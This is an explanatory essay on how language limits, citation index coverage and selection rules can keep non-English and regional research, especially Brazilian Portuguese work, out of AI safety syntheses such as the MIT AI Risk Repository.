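# Does AI safety evidence synthesis overlook regional venues and non-English research?

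## How evidence gets into a review, and how language can keep it out

Evidence synthesis combines many studies or reports to give an overall picture of a subject. Much of what policymakers and researchers know about AI safety, the field concerned with how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, comes from syntheses. Well-known ones include the International AI Safety Report, written by a panel of experts; the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks; and the AI Incident Database (AIID), which editors build from reports that people submit. All of them select from a much larger body of work, some of it in languages other than English.

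Systematic reviewers fix their search and inclusion rules in advance and report both, so that another team can check their work. An expert report is looser, because its writers and reviewers choose the sources without an exhaustive search. Most measurements of how studies get lost come from systematic reviews in medicine and the social sciences, where written rules make it possible to count them. No such measurement seems to exist for AI safety as a whole. Figures from medicine can therefore help identify what can go wrong in AI safety, but they are a poor guide to how often it does.

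Suppose two researchers at a university in Recife write 500 harmful requests in Portuguese, send them to a popular chatbot and find that it complies with 20% of them. They write the paper in Portuguese and present it at a Brazilian computing conference. This study is invented, but similar research exists. *Avaliação do NeMo Guardrails como um Firewall para a Interação Usuário-LLM* (Alves, Castro and colleagues, 2025), presented at Brazil's cybersecurity symposium, evaluates a toolkit that filters messages between a user and a chatbot. Now suppose that a year after the Recife paper, a team in Toronto starts a systematic review of how often chatbots comply with harmful requests.

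### What can remove the study

The Toronto team begins with citation indexes, which are databases of publication records such as Scopus, Web of Science and OpenAlex. These indexes vary a good deal in coverage, the share of existing publications they contain. The Recife paper appeared at a regional venue, one that mainly serves a single country, region or language community. If an index does not list the venue, no search of that index will find the paper. The Brazilian Computer Society keeps its proceedings in an open online library, SOL, which by 2024 held more than 22,000 papers from over 150 events, according to Viterbo, Pereira and Casali (2024), in *SOL*. OpenAlex adds these proceedings automatically. Google Scholar does too, but only for series with more than 100 papers in five years, so it can miss a small workshop. To get the proceedings into other indexes, the library's staff must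 follow procedures that Viterbo and colleagues describe as often complex and slow.

The team can search SOL directly. Cochrane's *Technical Supplement to Chapter 4* (2024), a search guide from a leading producer of medical systematic reviews, rates searches of national and regional databases as "highly desirable" because these databases often hold literature that no other index lists. But Souza, Sales and Palmeira report in *pySol* (2024) that when they tried SOL's search form in December 2023, they had to open each result and generate its citation separately, which meant 400 repetitions for a search with 400 hits. They wrote a program to automate this, and SOL may have improved since, but a team with twenty other databases to search could easily skip this one.

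Even an indexed paper has to match the search string, the combination of keywords that the team types in. An English string built around "safety" will not match *segurança*, the Portuguese word for both safety and security. Few teams search in other languages. Rasmussen and Montgomery (2018), in *The prevalence of and factors associated with inclusion of non-English language studies*, examined all 123 reviews that the Campbell Collaboration, a publisher of social-science reviews, had issued by July 2016. Only 11 used search terms in a language other than English. An English abstract can let an English search find a paper written in another language, and Brazilian authors often supply one. The article by Souza and colleagues, for example, has an English abstract, though its text and keywords are in Portuguese.

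Then there may be a language limit, a rule or search setting that removes documents not written in a given language, usually English. In a random sample of 535 medical reviews, Helbach, Pieper and colleagues (2022), in *Restrictions and their reporting in systematic reviews of effectiveness*, found that 46.4% had such a limit and another 18.3% did not report whether they had one. Of the 248 reviews with a limit, 8 gave a reason, nearly always a shortage of money or of language skills. (Helbach and colleagues left out reviews not written in English themselves, also for lack of resources.)

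The stage at which a language limit applies affects whether reviewers can count the papers it excludes. During screening, reviewers read titles, abstracts and then full texts, so they see the Portuguese paper before rejecting it and can count it. A limit set in the database's search form removes the record before anyone has seen it. It can also remove English papers. Aali and Shokraneh report in *No Limitations to Language, Date, Publication Type, and Publication Status* that many records have an empty language field, that most of these are in English, and that a search for English records drops them. They draw on their experience as information specialists and give no rate. In 130 of the 248 reviews, Helbach and colleagues could not tell at which stage the limit applied. Only 29 reviews gave the number of papers removed for language during screening, and the median was 2. That number is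 hard to interpret because some of those papers would have been excluded for other reasons, and the searches had presumably missed other non-English papers.

Suppose the fullest account of the Recife test, with all the data, is a master's thesis in the university's institutional repository, its online archive of theses, reports and papers. A thesis is grey literature, meaning a document issued outside academic journals and conferences. Cochrane requires its review teams to include studies regardless of publication status unless they justify an exclusion. But under its conduct standards, searching for theses and reports is only "highly desirable", while searching clinical trial registers is mandatory. A team can therefore follow every mandatory rule and be willing to include a thesis, yet never find one.

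A review team that finds a non-English paper still needs someone who can read it. Rasmussen and Montgomery asked review authors what made it hard to include non-English studies and got answers about 47 reviews. The respondents cited cost and time for 18 of the reviews, a lack of translators or translation tools for 17, and a lack of language skills within the team for 12. In one Campbell review, the authors mentioned German and French studies that they had found and thought possibly relevant but had not assessed.

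Reading papers in other languages may be less of an obstacle than it seems. In *An efficient strategy allowed English speaking reviewers*, English-speaking reviewers used ten guiding questions to judge whether 133 articles in 19 other languages were eligible. They wrongly rejected 6 of the 53 eligible articles and wrongly accepted 8 of the 80 ineligible ones. Those articles reported trials, which follow a more predictable format than chatbot tests do. But machine translation has become much better and cheaper, so reviewers probably exclude fewer papers because they can't read them than they did in 2016, though translation can't help with papers their search didn't find.

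Reviewers might also find the Recife paper by citation searching. They can search backwards, through the reference lists of the papers they have included, or forwards, using an index to find later papers that cite those. Neither method depends on keywords, and Cochrane notes that most studies comparing search methods found at least one relevant paper by forwards searching that other searches had missed. Backwards searching fails if no included paper cites the Recife study. Forwards searching is more promising because Brazilian authors cite the English literature. For example, Alves and colleagues cite Do-Not-Answer, an English set of requests that a chatbot should refuse. A team that looked up everything citing Do-Not-Answer could find their paper at the Brazilian symposium, but only if the index lists the symposium, which was the original problem.

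Losses compound across hurdles, so if each of five independently lets through 80% of Brazilian papers, only about a third pass all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Real hurdles are not independent, since a paper with an English abstract is more likely to pass several of them. But a review can still lose most of a literature without any one rule looking severe.

### Language, country and venue

People arguing about language bias tend to conflate four facts about a paper: its language of publication, the language studied (the one in which the authors tested the AI system), the country where the authors work, and the indexes that list the venue. These go together in the Recife study. Its authors work in Brazil, tested the system in Portuguese, and wrote the paper in Portuguese, and perhaps only OpenAlex lists the venue.

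A paper's language often doesn't match where the research was done or who published it. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes safety training for a Brazilian-Portuguese language model at Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, but the paper is in English. Melo and Souza (2026), in *Levados em Consideração*, measured social bias in the Portuguese output of four models, including GPT-4o. They wrote in Portuguese, but their publisher is international.

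| | Language of publication | Language studied | Authors' country | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented study | Portuguese | Portuguese | Brazil | Brazilian conference |
| *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* | English | Portuguese | Brazil | International preprint server |
| Melo and Souza | Portuguese | Portuguese | Brazil | Proceedings from the Association for Computational Linguistics |

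An English-only limit excludes Melo and Souza but keeps *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*. A synthesis may therefore include many Brazilian authors or Portuguese test results and still contain no papers written in Portuguese.

A gap in a synthesis can also mean either that little was written on the subject, in which case someone needs to do the research, or that the search missed what was written, in which case someone needs to search better. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026), which presents a public ranking of language models on Portuguese tasks, shows how hard it can be to tell which. It stated in March that "to the best of our knowledge" no benchmark in Portuguese tested a model's safeguards, and it introduced a translation of the 939 requests in Do-Not-Answer to fill the gap. The qualifier limits the claim to what the search had found. Two months earlier, *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) had reported results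 from the Portuguese part of a safety benchmark. Timing may explain the discrepancy, or a narrower idea of what counts as a safeguard test, but language does not, since both papers are in English.

Rasmussen and Montgomery found the same ambiguity on a larger scale. Of the 123 reviews they examined, 108 did not exclude non-English studies, yet only 17 contained any. They note that relevant studies may not have existed or that the review teams may have missed them, but they did not check which.

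### How much a missing study matters

For a review that reports an average, the damage follows from a short formula. Let m be the share of the evidence that the review misses, E the average result of the included studies and N the average result of the missed ones. The review reports E. The true average is

(1 − m) × E + m × N,

and subtracting this from E leaves

error = m × (E − N).

Suppose there are ten studies of equal weight on how often chatbots comply with harmful requests. The Toronto team finds eight, which average 30%. The two it misses, including the Recife paper, average 20%. Then m = 0.2, E = 0.30 and N = 0.20. The average across all ten is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.28, so the team's estimate is too high by 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02, or two percentage points.

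Missing a fifth of the evidence changed the average only slightly here, and would not have changed it at all if the missed studies had agreed with the included ones. The share missed also limits the error. With m = 0.2 and E = 0.30, the review can overstate the true figure by at most 0.06 (if N is 0) and understate it by at most 0.14 (if N is 1). People who infer a serious bias from a low count of foreign-language papers are trying to work out the error from m alone, which is impossible.

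*Safety Is Not Universal* offers some evidence on how E and N might compare. It found that the weaknesses its authors had seen in English carried over almost entirely to Portuguese. If that held generally, missing the Portuguese tests would barely change an average. But this result concerns the language being tested, and papers written in Portuguese might differ from papers written in English for other reasons, such as which models the authors chose or which findings they thought worth submitting abroad.

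The formula also applies only if the reader wants the overall average. A Brazilian regulator may care only about Portuguese. If the two missed studies are the only ones in that language, the regulator reads 30% where the right figure is 20%. The error is then E − N, the full ten points, and is not reduced by the small m.

A catalogue of risks or incidents works differently because it doesn't average its entries, so the entries it has can't make up for a missing one. If a search misses 50 documents and 47 of them describe risks the catalogue already lists, the catalogue still lacks the risks described in the other three, however large it is and however well the 47 agree with it.

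Deciding what counts as an equivalent takes judgement. If fraudsters clone a voice to trick someone into sending money through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, a catalogue of risk types probably already covers the case under voice-cloning fraud. But an incident database that omits the event has lost it, because no other entry records it. In expert reports, one overlooked paper usually has little effect on an estimate of how often something happens, but it can disprove a claim that nobody has observed a certain failure.

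### Three questions for any synthesis

Any claim that a synthesis overlooks regional or non-English work therefore comes down to three questions:

1. What do its selection rules exclude?
2. How much relevant work exists outside them?
3. Would including that work change a conclusion?

A review's methods section should state what its rules exclude, although nearly a fifth of the reviews that Helbach and colleagues sampled did not mention language. Finding out how much relevant research lies outside a review requires searching elsewhere, and the amount can be surprisingly large. Cochrane cites a review of social interventions for which databases such as MEDLINE, the main medical index, yielded 4 of the 69 relevant studies, while a specialist transport database yielded about half.

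Establishing whether a conclusion would change is the hardest step, because someone must read the missing work and then redo the average or compare the catalogue entry by entry. Researchers in medicine and ecology have sometimes done this with non-English studies, but many investigations stop earlier. Cochrane lists several that found additional relevant publications in specialist databases, and says it is unclear whether these would have changed the reviews' conclusions.

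## What Scopus, Web of Science and OpenAlex cover

The Toronto team's chances of finding the Recife paper depend first on how each index is compiled. At Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, and Web of Science, owned by the data company Clarivate, people use written rules to decide which journals and conferences to admit. OpenAlex, which the non-profit OurResearch launched in 2022, uses software to collect records from other databases and archives. It lists most of what the software finds, with no admissions process.

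### How a journal, conference or thesis gets in

According to Elsevier's *content policy and selection* page, a journal can be considered for Scopus if it has peer review, a registered serial number, a publishing history, a public statement on ethics, and titles and abstracts in English. The articles can be in another language. A board of outside experts then assesses each journal that qualifies. The board's criteria include how often papers in Scopus cite the journal, whether the journal has an English home page, and whether its editors and authors come from a broad range of places. The last criterion disadvantages regional venues almost by definition, since an excellent Brazilian journal with Brazilian authors could still do badly on it.

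According to Clarivate's *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria*, its in-house editors check each journal for Web of Science against 24 quality criteria, and journals that meet four more, based mainly on citations, can enter a more selective set of lists. Like Elsevier, Clarivate requires English titles and abstracts. It also asks for references, names and affiliations in Roman script, so a Chinese or Arabic journal has to transliterate its bibliographies. Its rule on geography is less strict than Elsevier's, because the mix of authors only has to fit the journal's stated scope. For example, a journal that presents itself as Brazilian can have Brazilian authors. For the selective lists, though, most authors should already have a publication history in Web of Science, which disadvantages journals whose authors have always published elsewhere.

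Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and the rules for indexing conferences are stricter. Clarivate's *Conference proceedings citation index evaluation process and selection criteria* says that conference organisers cannot submit their own proceedings. Only publishers that have formed a partnership with Clarivate can, and Clarivate turns some publishers away because too many apply. The editors judge each volume separately against 26 criteria and reject it if it fails one, so acceptance one year does not guarantee acceptance the next. They give priority to conferences from the current and previous year, so older proceedings have little chance. Elsevier sends conference series through the same board as journals.

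Dissertations are even less likely to appear in Scopus, because Elsevier does not consider them when it selects books. Scopus does include preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, but only from selected servers and only from 2017 onward. It keeps them separate from the main collection, and its built-in AI search tool does not use them.

OpenAlex's *How it's built* describes software that continuously collects records from Crossref and DataCite, the agencies that register DOIs (permanent identifiers for publications), and from PubMed, the preprint server arXiv and thousands of institutional repositories. OpenAlex does not require an English abstract, but a paper still needs a registered DOI or a deposit in a repository that OpenAlex harvests, and small journals don't always manage either.

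Whether OpenAlex's default search includes a thesis depends on when its record arrived. OpenAlex's *Repositories* says that the software checks about 5,000 repository addresses every day. If a record matches a paper already in the database, the software adds it to that paper as another copy. If nothing matches, as is usual for a thesis, it creates a new entry. But the unmatched records that came in when OpenAlex rebuilt its system in November 2025 went into an "expansion" set, which default searches leave out. Suppose the Recife thesis has no DOI and its author deposited it in 2024 in a repository that OpenAlex harvests. The Toronto team would miss it on the default settings but could find it by adding one term to the query. If the author had deposited it in 2026, the default search would have included it.

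The rebuild made OpenAlex much larger. Aaron Tay, a data librarian at Singapore Management University, puts it at over 464 million works, against around 90 million in Scopus. About 192 million of the OpenAlex works are the optional extra records, whose details are less reliable. The blog post *Walden* (2026), named after the rebuild, reports that repository records for publications from 2018 to 2024 rose from 7.1 million before the rebuild to 45.4 million after it. A country's coverage can also jump for purely technical reasons. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports that a new connection to Japanese repositories replaced 74 failing ones and added about 4.6 million records.

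### How much of the literature each index holds

Nobody has a complete list of everything published, so researchers measure a database's coverage against the best substitute they can find. The result depends heavily on which substitute they use.

In June 2014, Mongeon and Paul-Hus matched the title lists of Web of Science and Scopus against the 63,013 active academic journals in Ulrich's, a large commercial directory of periodicals (*The Journal Coverage of Web of Science and Scopus*, 2015). English-language journals made up a larger share of each index than of the directory in all four broad fields they examined. Maddi, Maisonobe and Boukacem-Zeghmouri (2024), in *Geographical and Disciplinary Coverage of Open Access Journals*, started instead from an international directory of 62,701 open access (free-to-read) titles.

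*Recalibrating the scope of scholarly publishing* (Khanna, Ball and colleagues, 2022) identified 25,671 active journals that use Open Journal Systems, a free program for managing submissions and publishing articles. These journals were in 136 countries, with four-fifths in the Global South. *A criteria-based assessment of the coverage of Scopus and Web of Science* (Aksnes and Sivertsen, 2019) compared both indexes with Norway's national register, a nearly complete list of the country's research publications kept for funding purposes.

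| Study | What it took as the whole | Web of Science | Scopus | OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mongeon and Paul-Hus | Active academic journals, 2014 | 22% | 32% | Did not exist yet |
| Maddi and colleagues | Open access titles, 2024 | 10% | 12% | 55% |
| Khanna and colleagues | Journals using Open Journal Systems, 2020 | 1.2% | 5.7% or 7.2% | 63.8% |
| Aksnes and Sivertsen | Norwegian research publications | 69% | 72% | Did not exist yet |

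(Khanna and colleagues give one Scopus figure in their abstract and the other in their results.)

Estimates of how much of the literature Web of Science covers therefore range from 1.2% to 69%, mostly because the studies compare it against different lists. Khanna and colleagues looked at journals that use free software, which tend to be small, and 45% of the ones they found are in Indonesia. Norway's register is near the opposite extreme, because Norwegian researchers write 87% of their publications in English and the register includes what they publish abroad. The Norwegian study also counts papers, while the other three count titles.

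Counting journals instead of articles exaggerates how much more African research OpenAlex covers than Web of Science. Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck (2024), in *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex*, found 3,511 African journals in OpenAlex, 589 in Scopus and 434 in Web of Science. OpenAlex therefore had about eight times as many journals as Web of Science. For articles published in those journals from 1996 to 2022, OpenAlex had about 1,055,000 and Web of Science about 358,000. That ratio is about three to one, because the journals missing from Web of Science are mostly small.

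Shares can mislead in the other direction. Maddi and colleagues calculated a coverage index for each region:

coverage index = (region's share of the titles in the database) ÷ (region's share of the titles in the directory)

A value of 1 means that a region's share of the database equals its share of the directory. Oceania scored 4.30 in Web of Science, 3.39 in Scopus and 1.46 in OpenAlex. Africa was about as under-represented in OpenAlex as in Web of Science, but OpenAlex lists more than five times as many of the directory's titles. If Africa had 10% of the directory and 5% of each database (invented shares), its index would be 0.5 in both, but Web of Science would list about 310 African titles and OpenAlex about 1,700. For a reviewer who wants to find African papers, the number of titles is more useful than the index.

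Several of these results are out of date, including the figures for Open Journal Systems. In 2015 Web of Science added its Emerging Sources Citation Index, which covers journals that meet its quality criteria but not its citation criteria, and the number of Portuguese documents it recorded rose from 5,628 in 2014 to 14,685 in 2015. The project behind Open Journal Systems now counts more than 52,000 journals, according to *Details of publications using software by the Public Knowledge Project*, and OpenAlex has begun importing the project's data directly.

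### How much of each index is in English

*Web of Science and Scopus language coverage* (Vera-Baceta, Thelwall and Kousha) provides the most detailed count by language, covering about six million documents that the two indexes listed for 2018. English made up 92.64% of the documents in Scopus and 95.37% of those in Web of Science.

They also split the documents by research area, which matters more for AI. Their "technology" group includes computer science, engineering, energy, chemical engineering and materials science. Adding up the languages in that group puts English at about 94% in Scopus and nearly 99% in Web of Science, so on this evidence the technical part of each index is slightly more English than the index as a whole.

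| Documents from 2018 | Scopus, all areas | Web of Science, all areas | Scopus, technology | Web of Science, technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86,821 | 7,231 | 68,362 | 3,047 |
| Japanese | 8,998 | 1,397 | 4,123 | 429 |
| Portuguese | 11,734 | 12,560 | 2,373 | 1,191 |

Web of Science has more Portuguese documents than Scopus overall, but Scopus has twice as many in computing, so it is the better choice for a reviewer looking for Portuguese computing research. Vera-Baceta and colleagues left Indonesian and Arabic out of their analysis because each language made up less than 0.01% (roughly 300 documents) of at least one index.

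One needs to know the share of English in a broader collection to judge whether these shares reflect what researchers write or what the indexes leave out. In *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex*, Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2024) examined articles published from 2000 to 2020. By OpenAlex's labels, 75% were in English, compared with 96% in Web of Science. To check the labels, 14 people drew a sample of 6,836 articles, looked for the full text of each, and established the language of 5,747. After correcting for labelling errors, the team estimated that 68% of the articles in OpenAlex were in English.

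### What wrong language labels do to a search

OpenAlex mislabelled the language of many papers because its software inferred it from the abstract (or, failing that, the title), which is often in English even when the paper is not. Céspedes and colleagues estimate that OpenAlex had labelled as English about 5.5 million articles in Chinese, 4 million in Russian and 3.6 million in Korean.

The effect on a search can be worked out from their figures. Let D be the number of articles labelled as Chinese. The coders found that 63.7% of these really were Chinese, which makes 0.637 × D. They also estimated that the true number of Chinese articles in the database was 93% higher than the labelled number, or 1.93 × D. A search restricted to Chinese would therefore return

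(0.637 × D) ÷ (1.93 × D) ≈ 0.33,

or about a third of the Chinese articles that OpenAlex holds. For Russian the result is also about a third, although for a different reason. The Russian label was right 95.5% of the time, but the software applied it to far too few articles. Portuguese did better, with over 90% of its labels correct and fewer articles missing. Céspedes and colleagues suggest that this may be thanks to Latin America's well-kept open repositories.

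Anyone who used the language labels to count Chinese research on a subject would get far too low a number. If a review team ticked "English only", some Chinese-language papers with English abstracts would still pass the filter, and the team would notice only on opening the full text. This is almost the only point in the review process where an error helps a non-English paper.

These rates predate the 2025 rebuild and may not be specific to OpenAlex. The review article *OpenAlex* (2025) cites a separate check from the same year that found no clear difference between OpenAlex and Web of Science in how accurately they distinguish English from other languages. Both findings could be right if the errors are mostly in journals that Web of Science doesn't list, but that is a guess.

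Missing abstracts also limit searches, because they leave a keyword search with little more than the title to match. *Sorting the Babble in Babel* (2025), a test of language-detection software, includes counts of OpenAlex articles from December 2024 by language. From those counts, 64% of Portuguese articles had an abstract, against 59% of English, 31% of Russian and under 3% of Japanese ones. The Japanese figure is probably too low, because OpenAlex takes the language from the abstract where it can, so a Japanese article with an English abstract is likely to be counted as English. Still, a team that searches OpenAlex for a concept that authors tend to mention only in the abstract is likely to miss a good deal of Japanese work.

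### How the choice of index changes a country's output

The same differences affect claims about which countries do the most research. Mongeon and Paul-Hus counted articles from 2013 by the country of their authors:

| | Web of Science | Scopus |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 352,477 | 451,292 |
| China | 207,979 | 322,041 |
| China as a percentage of the United States | 59% | 71% |
| India | 48,591 (11th in the world) | 85,100 (6th) |

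Switching from Web of Science to Scopus raises the American article count by 28% and the Chinese count by 55%. An analyst who used Web of Science for one report and Scopus for the next would find that China had gained twelve percentage points on the United States, even if neither country's output had changed. Chinese journals probably account for part of the difference. Of the natural science and engineering journals published in China that at least one of the indexes listed, 56% were only in Scopus.

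These counts are old and cover all of science, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to AI. But a chart of AI papers by country also depends on the database behind it, and a sudden jump is a reason to check whether the database changed.

### Are the missing journals worse?

Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck point out that Scopus and Web of Science aim to be selective, while OpenAlex aims to be comprehensive. A low percentage for Scopus or Web of Science in the first table above is therefore not a failure by their own standards. Clarivate says it is strict in order to keep Web of Science "free of compromised content", and there is plenty of bad content to keep out. In the sample that Céspedes and colleagues checked by hand, 19% of the documents that OpenAlex classified as articles were not research articles, and some did not come from academic journals.

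Khanna and colleagues tested the suspicion that most journals outside the big indexes are fraudulent, taking authors' fees and skipping peer review. They compared their 25,671 journals with two well-known lists of suspected "predatory" publishers and found 1.0% on one and 1.4% on the other. But the compiler of one list stopped updating it in 2017, and a small Indonesian journal may be missing from both only because nobody checked it. Khanna and several co-authors also disclose that they work with the project that makes Open Journal Systems. Their result makes widespread fraud unlikely, but it leaves open whether the average article is as good as the average article in Scopus, because none of the coverage studies graded the articles themselves.

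Some of the entry rules have little to do with quality. Roman-script references make a journal easier to index, and an English home page makes it easier for foreigners to use, but neither makes the research sounder. Quality is also a weaker argument for selective indexing in evidence synthesis than in, say, university rankings. Systematic reviewers are supposed to assess each study they include, so they don't need an index to screen whole journals for them first. And a team that accepts English preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, has little reason to reject peer-reviewed Brazilian conference papers on quality grounds.

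### Computer science and AI safety

It is hard to say how far the general figures apply to computer science. The gap is not confined to the humanities or to local subjects, since Khanna and colleagues classed 15.9% of their journals as engineering and computer science, almost the same as the 16.1% in Scopus. But their study and the one by Mongeon and Paul-Hus are both about journals, and a field that publishes mainly through conferences and preprints could be covered better or worse.

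*Walden* reports that the number of OpenAlex publications from 2018 to 2024 with a conference as their source fell 42% after the rebuild, from 1.33 million to 0.77 million. It seems more likely that many of these records lost their label than that the papers disappeared, because records with no source type rose by 4.7 million. Either way, a team that limits an OpenAlex search to conferences will now get fewer papers than it would have in September 2025.

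Preprints probably narrow the gap. If the Recife researchers posted an English version of their paper on arXiv, OpenAlex would list it whether or not it indexed the conference proceedings. Scopus might have it in its separate preprint collection, but a search of its main database, which the MIT AI Risk Repository used, would not find it. Preprints don't help researchers who write only in Portuguese and only for a Brazilian audience.

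None of these studies examined AI safety research, and its coverage rates could be higher or lower than the ones they report. Safety researchers outside the English-speaking countries may be unusually keen to publish in English, since most of the work they respond to is in English. In that case, the indexes would miss less than the tables suggest. They would miss more if much of the local work is in workshop papers, theses and reports, which the selective indexes cover worst. To measure coverage directly, researchers could compile a list of AI safety papers without using the indexes, for example from the proceedings of a few national computing conferences, and then look up each paper in Scopus, Web of Science and OpenAlex. Compiling the list would be harder than the lookup, because it requires people who read the languages and can recognise a safety paper when its authors call it something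 else.

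## The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a free online catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland collect frameworks, meaning published lists or classifications of AI risks. They copy each risk word for word and file it under one of 24 subdomains, such as "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation". *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) described a first version drawn from 43 frameworks. By the time the journal *Patterns* published the paper in 2026, the catalogue held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

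Peter Slattery, who leads the project, told MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, that the literature on AI risk is scattered across journals, preprints and industry reports. He worried that decision-makers might "miss important concerns, and develop collective blind spots". The literature is also scattered across languages, but the repository takes only documents in English. No other well-known AI safety synthesis has a language limit written down as clearly. The limit probably removed very little from the team's database search. It could matter more for reports by governments, companies and institutes, because the team relies almost entirely on other people to point those out.

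### How the team chose its documents

On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus for papers whose title, abstract or keywords mentioned AI, a word such as "risk" or "harm", and a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy". The search string limits the results to English. The team ran the same search on seven preprint servers, including arXiv and the Social Science Research Network. All seven are international and hold mostly English papers. They do not include servers for one country or region, such as ChinaXiv or Latin America's SciELO Preprints.

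Slattery and colleagues' inclusion rules also excluded non-English documents, "due to resource constraints related to their retrieval and translation". Reviews rarely give any reason for such a limit, judging by the medical reviews that Helbach and colleagues examined. But because the search string had already limited results to English, nobody knows how many records the limit removed.

Other rules can exclude regional work even when it is in English. The team left out theses and book chapters because pilot searches suggested that they would add many records to screen but few relevant ones. It also left out documents about a single location, industry or category of risk because it wanted broad classifications. (It added the rule about single categories after registering its protocol.) These rules would exclude a classification of AI risks in Brazilian public services, whatever its language.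 Documents from national bodies can still qualify if the risks they describe could arise anywhere. The 74 frameworks include documents from the British government, the US standards agency NIST and TC260, China's technical committee for cybersecurity standards.

The searches produced 17,288 unique records. To avoid reading them all, two reviewers used ASReview, a program that learns from reviewers' decisions and moves likely matches to the front of the queue. They stopped after 7,945 records, when they were no longer finding relevant papers. The team already knew of four important papers, and the program's first model had placed one of them several thousand records further down the queue. The reviewers found it only after switching to a second model, so the search may have missed some English frameworks as well.

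The team read 91 documents in full and included 21. It found 13 more by following citations and another 9 by asking the people who wrote the included documents, and other experts, what was missing, for a total of 43. The repository has since grown through recommendations, of which the team received 122 and accepted 31 between May 2024 and December 2025.

The paper's limitations section leaves out the language limit. It covers the lack of duplicate coding, the exclusion of specialised taxonomies and the absence of any measure of how likely or severe each risk is. The supplement lists each document's country but not its language. When the repository launched, BigDATAwire (2024) reported the team's warning that it might have missed unpublished, niche or emerging risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, is more open about the limits of a separate product that maps how governance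 documents cover each risk. It warns that the roughly 1,000 documents in that product are mostly in English and of US origin.

### What the English filter probably removed

Scopus has English abstracts for papers in other languages, so a Portuguese paper about a "taxonomy of AI risks" could have matched every keyword in the search string and still been excluded by the last clause.

A rough estimate of the loss is possible. Nine of the 21 documents from the search are preprints, which presumably came from the preprint servers, so Scopus supplied about 12. Vera-Baceta and colleagues' counts put English at about 94% of the technology documents in Scopus. If frameworks are as common among the other 6%, the filter removed about

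12 × 0.06 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 0.8

of a framework. The inputs are shaky. The language shares are from 2018 and cover all of technology, and 12 is a small number to extrapolate from. But even if frameworks were three times as common in the non-English papers, the filter would have removed only two or three. Anyone with access to Scopus could check this by running the string again without its last clause and reading what appears.

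The estimate covers only what Scopus indexes, so it leaves out frameworks in other journals and proceedings, as well as nearly everything that ministries, standards bodies and companies publish themselves. Fifteen of the repository's 74 documents are reports by organisations, and the database search found none of them. Two came from citations and 13 from experts.

### Where the other documents came from

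In all, 53 of the 74 documents (72%) came from citations or from people. A framework that nobody in those networks had read or cited had little chance of joining them. The supplement gives the country of each document's main author or issuer, which makes it possible to compare the routes:

| Route | Documents | From the US, UK, Canada or Australia | From China, including Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
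| Database search | 21 | 11 (52%) | 3 |
| Citations | 13 | 4 (31%) | 3 |
| First round of experts | 9 | 4 (44%) | 2 |
| Later recommendations | 31 | 23 (74%) | 3 |
| Total | 74 | 42 (57%) | 11 |

The 13 documents found by following citations were the most geographically varied group, with papers from India, Iran, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands. The 31 added later through recommendations were the least varied, and they raised the four English-speaking countries' share of the repository from 44% of the first 43 documents to 57% of all 74. The numbers are small, and some of the shift may reflect who was publishing, since American and British institutions issued many reports on AI risk in those years. But the recommendations came from people who had written documents already in the repository, other experts whom the team consulted and people who used a public form on its website. These people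 are likely to know the same literature as the team. At least three of the 31 later additions have a co-author who also worked on the repository.

Anyone can use the form, so a researcher in Seoul or Nairobi could propose a local framework. If it were in Korean or Swahili, the team would have to reject it under its rule. The methods section gives only the total numbers of accepted and rejected recommendations. Breaking down the rejections by reason would show whether people are already proposing non-English frameworks, and would take the team little work.

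No document in the list comes from Africa, Japan, South Korea, France or Russia. The only one from Latin America is a paper on the social impacts of AI by Paes and colleagues at the Federal University of ABC in Brazil. They presented it at the Brazilian Technology Symposium, a regional venue, but Springer published the proceedings in English and the database search found it.

Any gaps in the repository can spread to other syntheses. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that the International AI Safety Report cites the initiative's resources, and other projects use the repository's categories to sort news stories about AI incidents. The repository's 74 sources also include the 2024 and 2025 editions of the report. If a Korean framework is missing from both the repository and the report, readers of one won't find it by following citations to the other.

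### Do important frameworks get translated?

The obvious defence of an English-only rule is that important frameworks eventually get translated into English. Slattery and colleagues came close to this defence in an earlier version of their paper, where they said that their method aimed to capture the most "widely recognized" taxonomies.

The repository's Chinese documents offer some support. Nine of the 11 are papers by university or company researchers, who appear to have written in English from the start. The other two are institutional frameworks: TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) and the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), published by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI. Under the repository's rule, the team must have read English versions of both. It also added each within a year of publication. The order of the list suggests that TC260's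 framework entered in the December 2024 update, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) includes the Shanghai framework among the nine additions of December 2025.

But these two cases can't show how often frameworks are translated, because an untranslated one couldn't have appeared in the list. A fair test would start from a list compiled in another language, such as the risk frameworks that Japanese researchers cite most, and count how many have an English version. Nobody seems to have done this for AI risk. Issuers also differ in how much they want foreign readers. A standards committee with diplomatic ambitions has good reason to pay for a translation, but a consumer group or a provincial university may not.

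An English version also does not guarantee inclusion. Both institutional Chinese frameworks were added because someone knew about them and recommended them. Two other documents have English versions but are not on the list. One is Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business*, which the government published in 2024 with an appendix describing AI risks. The other is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which TC260 issued the same year and researchers at Georgetown University translated. The team could reasonably have rejected both because neither is mainly a classification of risks, or perhaps nobody proposed them.

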